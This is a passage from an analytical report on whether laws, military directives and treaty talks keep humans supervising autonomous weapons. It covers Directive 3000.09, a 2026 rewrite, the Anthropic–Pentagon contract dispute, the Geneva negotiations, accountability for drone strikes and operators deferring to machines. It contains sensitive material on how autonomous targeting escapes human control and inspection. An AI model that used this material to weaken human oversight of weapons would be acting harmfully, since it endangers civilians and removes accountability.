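| New metro lines | Leaves | Stays | Stays | Leaves | Often left |
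| Old metro lines | Leaves | Stays | Stays | Leaves | Mostly stayed |
| Mining trucks | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Left many mines |
| Aurora's International trucks, Texas | Stays | Stays | Leaves | Leaves | Left in 2026 |
| Aurora's Paccar trucks, Texas | Stays | Stays | Leaves | Leaves | Returned in 2025 |
| Delivery drones | Mixed | Leaves | Leaves | Mixed | Left |
| Airliners | Leaves | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stayed |
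| Software agents | Mixed | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaving |

The severity of an error and the cost of the human each predict six of the eight outcomes, rules predict five, and controlled surroundings predict three. With so few cases, a difference of one means little, but controlled surroundings predict less than their reputation suggests. Robotaxis are also evidence against their importance, since these vehicles lost their drivers on busy public streets. The effect of rules is hard to separate from that of error severity, because regulators usually write rules to prevent accidents, as the European study of airline crews shows.

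Every outcome in the table matches at least two of the four explanations. But none of the four explains why old metro lines mostly kept their drivers while many new ones run without them, or why Aurora's Paccar trucks had observers and its International trucks did not. Each explanation predicts the same outcome for old and new metro lines, and the same outcome for both makes of truck. Old lines kept their drivers largely because somebody would have had to pay to rebuild the lines. Aurora put observers back in the Paccar trucks because Paccar asked it to, and Aurora needed those trucks until it had others.

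## Whether laws and military rules keep a human in control

Anyone forecasting the end of human supervision of weapons needs to know whether rules keep a person in charge or only describe what armed forces already do. If rules keep the person there, supervision could end soon after an official signs a new policy. Otherwise, a new policy would change little by itself. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the existing rules are mostly national, and the United States has published the most detailed ones.

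### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Under the 2023 version, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the department has never formally defined. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and its surroundings.

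A commander can exercise such judgment before launch by choosing the weapon, the area and the time. The directive therefore doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, but anyone who wants to build such a weapon must get it through a senior review. Pentagon policy never uses the phrase "human in the loop," as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision.

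The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development starts. Before troops receive it, a second approval must come from the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition. A major change to the algorithms or the intended targets restarts the process. The review also covers a weapon with a mode in which it selects its own targets, even if crews would normally select them. The American military would therefore need senior approval for a drone designed to pick its own target whenever its link failed.

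Some weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people
- supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles in the same way
- weapons such as jammers that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or the CIA, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. Officials can also waive the review, although Congress has since passed a provision on notifying lawmakers of waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

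The exemption for defensive weapons describes existing practice. Phalanx had been in service for 32 years and Patriot for 28 when the Pentagon issued the first directive, and its officials wrote the exemption to cover such weapons, which nobody intended to switch off.

The directive may have had more influence on offensive weapons. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but also no Pentagon statement ruling it out. A Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). So outsiders can't tell whether the review has blocked weapons, whether it has discouraged companies from proposing them, or whether there have been none to review.

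The review plausibly discourages manufacturers from removing the operator. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator decides whether it strikes. Keeping the operator spares a manufacturer the review, but it may also make the drone hit the right targets more often. The public record doesn't show which reason mattered more.

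### The rewrite of 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline for the update was in early September. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, though the Pentagon may have finished one without announcing it.

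The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the adoption of AI, but it also directs agencies to make their systems "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor and correct them. This isn't possible with a drone that has lost its communications link, so the memorandum doesn't clearly support unsupervised weapons.

Five days later a Senate committee finished a draft law that would go further than the directive. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would make human judgment a statutory requirement and require that operators can supervise a weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control. The weapon would also have to record how it selected targets. The committee based much of its text on a bill, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), that would have personnel "consistently monitor" deployed weapons. Read literally,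 that wording would require a human on the loop and rule out weapons like the Harpy.

The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also assigns weapons checks to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. A legal duty to supervise would be less effective if the office had too few inspectors to test whether supervision works.

The Pentagon is reorganising itself around unmanned weapons and wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to be operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). One of the first tasks was to give the services directions on careers in robotics, so planners evidently expect people to work alongside the machines.

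### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon also clashed with the AI company Anthropic over who may set limits on military AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered suppliers in January to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the Arms Control Association, Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

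Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, justified the weapons safeguard in February by arguing that the best available models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human involved, and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He said fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them reliable. The Pentagon's spokesman replied that it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, but that it would not let any company dictate its operational decisions.

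Officially, both sides wanted a human involved for now, but they disagreed about who could require it. The Pentagon reasonably argued that elected governments should make such decisions, and that its directive already requires realistic testing, which should catch an unreliable weapon. But a government can rewrite its own directive, and the White House ordered a rewrite four months later. A contract clause would have stayed in force until both parties agreed to change it. Amodei's own reasoning, however, implies that the case for the clause weakens as models improve.

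Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked these measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order. The June memorandum then made the Pentagon's view general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable an AI system that troops depend on, and to drop companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with limited exceptions.

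The dispute had little direct effect on who selects targets for small drones. The V2U and the Molniya run compact image-recognition software on cheap computers, without a large language model. Models like Claude matter more at headquarters. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites reports that American forces used Claude in the war against Iran through Maven, the software that grew out of the Pentagon's drone-video project. A model that helps sort intelligence can influence what gets attacked without controlling a weapon, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons does not cover that use.

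### What other governments say and do

| Country | Stated position | Documented practice |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Defence ministry rules forbid fully autonomous operation | Operators select most targets; some tests without them |
| Russia | Existing law is enough | Operators select most targets; V2Us and some Molniyas select their own |
| China | Ban the use of a very narrow class of weapons | No public record of use in combat |
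| Israel | Opposed treaty negotiations | Has the Harpy; operators normally approve Iron Dome launches |

Ukraine's position is less clear than the table suggests. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from August 2026, reports that ministry rules require a human to verify targets in the final stage of an interception, but that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons. Both can be true if the ministry has working rules for particular systems but no general doctrine. In February, Ukraine and 34 other countries signed a declaration on responsible military AI, which the United States and China declined to sign, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. Neither the ministry's rules nor the declaration prevented the target-selection tests in Crimea that Mykhailo Fedorov described.

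China said in 2018 that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. But it defined these weapons so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify, so it can support such a ban without giving up anything it is known to be building. Among other things, the weapon would have to be impossible to stop once started and able to expand its own abilities by learning.

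A rule requiring human approval can result in very little supervision. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 that a system called Lavender had marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him that they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts must examine each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, a human approved every strike but often with almost no scrutiny.

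America's allies use similarly flexible wording. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. An officer could satisfy either requirement by carefully checking every target or by making one decision before launch.

### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. A push for negotiations failed that way in 2021, when opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel (Kahn, 2021, *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*).

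The members met again in Geneva in November 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported from the conference that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted it within a year. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 countries that supported or were open to a binding text. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia maintained that existing law already covers such weapons, according to JURIST, a legal news service.

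Much of the argument was about wording. At about two o'clock on the final night, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both were gone, and the members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

A group of government experts will work on that instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward, but Løvold, who plainly favours a treaty, considers it a defeat. It is at most a small step, because the same group had been formulating "elements of an instrument" since 2023. The United States or Russia can still veto the result, and even a binding protocol would apply only to countries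 that joined it.

Most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to ban some and limit the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross would ban those whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those designed to attack people. It would let armed forces use others only against military objects, for limited times and in limited areas, with a person able to step in.

Under these rules, the quadcopters that Alexander Kokhanovskyy described near Bakhmut would be illegal because their makers sent them to attack soldiers. Ships could keep using Phalanx under certain conditions. The Harpy is harder to classify because it attacks only radars, but its crew can't call it back. If the countries building the weapons joined, a treaty with these rules would therefore do more than Directive 3000.09 to keep humans supervising.

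### Who answers for a target chosen by class

Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack "any armoured vehicle" in a valley, the link fails, and the drone hits a school bus. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that it would be hard to hold anyone legally accountable. International criminal law normally requires intent tied to a particular attack, but the commander chose a class of target and never saw the bus. Since the drone sent back no pictures, investigators may not even be able to establish what it detected. The expert report discussed in Geneva assigned no responsibility to the companies that build the systems.

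The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt set out the opposing view in 2013, that existing law already covers this commander. On this view, the attack begins with the decision to launch, and anyone who plans an attack must take feasible precautions to check that the targets are military and to spare civilians. A commander who didn't find out whether buses used the valley, or how often the software mistakes a bus for a personnel carrier, had already broken those rules when the drone took off.

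Schmitt's view is stronger on duties than on punishment. The commander may have broken the law of war without having the intent needed for a war crime. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires that a person meant to cause a consequence or knew it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". Suppose, with invented figures, that tests give each launch a 1 percent chance of hitting civilians. An officer who launches one drone can honestly expect no such strike. For a general who orders 500 launches,

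chance that no launch hits civilians = 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.7%

The general can expect about five such strikes, and so could hardly claim not to have foreseen them. Responsibility would then move up the chain of command, from the operator to whoever read the test results and approved the campaign. No court has tested this reasoning, and a prosecutor would still have to link the general's knowledge to actual victims. A state, however, is responsible for its forces' violations regardless of what any individual intended.

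A target group can also change after a commander has approved it. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm sent after a tank formation that scatters during the 20 minutes before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt down individual tanks across the area, it is unclear whether the original approval still covers each attack.

### Does fear of blame keep commanders involved?

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes an incident from August 2009, when he led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. His snipers and machine-gunners had both reported enemy movement, and radio intercepts supported their reports, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

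Ramos concludes that humans must keep making lethal decisions in close ground combat, though he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. His story is weak evidence that people judge better than machines, since he had excellent information and still got it wrong. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped. The story is a much better illustration of accountability, because everyone knew who had given the order.

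But an organisation that fears blame needs only a person who can be blamed, whether or not that person has real control. After Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors charged the safety monitor, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and brought no criminal case against Uber. An Army board likewise recommended reprimanding the officer whose order preceded the Patriot launch at an F/A-18, although the battery had fired in automatic mode.

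Fear of blame can also make the person in the loop less useful. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that operators come under constant pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. An operator who wrongly overrules the software has to explain the decision alone, while one who follows it can blame the software. If Castellanos-Jankiewicz is right about the gap in the law, a commander who worries about prosecution might prefer a drone that sends back no pictures. There is no good public evidence on how often such fears determine what commanders do.

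### Places with different rules, and practice before and after

The war between Russia and Ukraine is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether rules keep a human in control. Both sides use similar cheap drones under similar jamming, but only Ukraine has a known rule against full autonomy. Unsupervised target selection is more common on the Russian side. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says Russia developed the V2U drone without the ethical or regulatory limits that Western countries have.

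However, Russian operators also select the targets for most Russian drones, though no known rule requires it. In 2025, V2Us made up about one percent of Russian launches, or less. A Ukrainian rule could therefore explain at most the small difference between the two armies, though new Molniyas have probably widened it since. Even that difference may not be due to the rule, because Ukraine also depends on allies who care about human control and rewards its crews for filmed hits. The fact that humans select most targets in both armies needs another explanation, such as false alarms or the cost of better computers.

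Rules within a single force give better evidence because the equipment stays the same. If the Hornet drone can really attack without its crew, the most obvious reason the Azov corps' crews still approve its targets is the corps' policy that an operator decides. The Patriot case is clearer, because launches stopped as soon as crews needed the Air Force's permission to fire. But the effect would have ended just as quickly if the Air Force had withdrawn that requirement.

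The 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 can't test whether the directive keeps a human in control, because it imposed no major new limits, according to advocates and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense. The 2026 rewrite would be a better test if it loosens the rules. The Air Force currently has a human decide whether its new combat drones release weapons. If it kept doing so after the Pentagon stopped requiring senior approval to let the drones decide, the directive could not have been the main reason for keeping a human in control.

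Civilian rules have had more obvious effects. California banned even tests of automated heavy trucks until April 2026, and airlines can't try flying with one pilot because regulators require two. But companies may keep people in trucks even where the law allows driverless ones, as Aurora did with its observers in Texas.

Enforcement probably explains much of the difference between roads and battlefields. A police officer can look into a truck's cab, and an Air Force headquarters knows when a Patriot battery has fired. But whether a drone selects its own target may depend on one software setting, which a unit can change in the field. An inspector examining the drone before launch would learn only what it can do, and after the attack there may be nothing left to inspect. The target-selection records in the Senate draft would help with drones that return or keep their link, but if a one-way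 drone has lost contact, its record would usually be destroyed with it.
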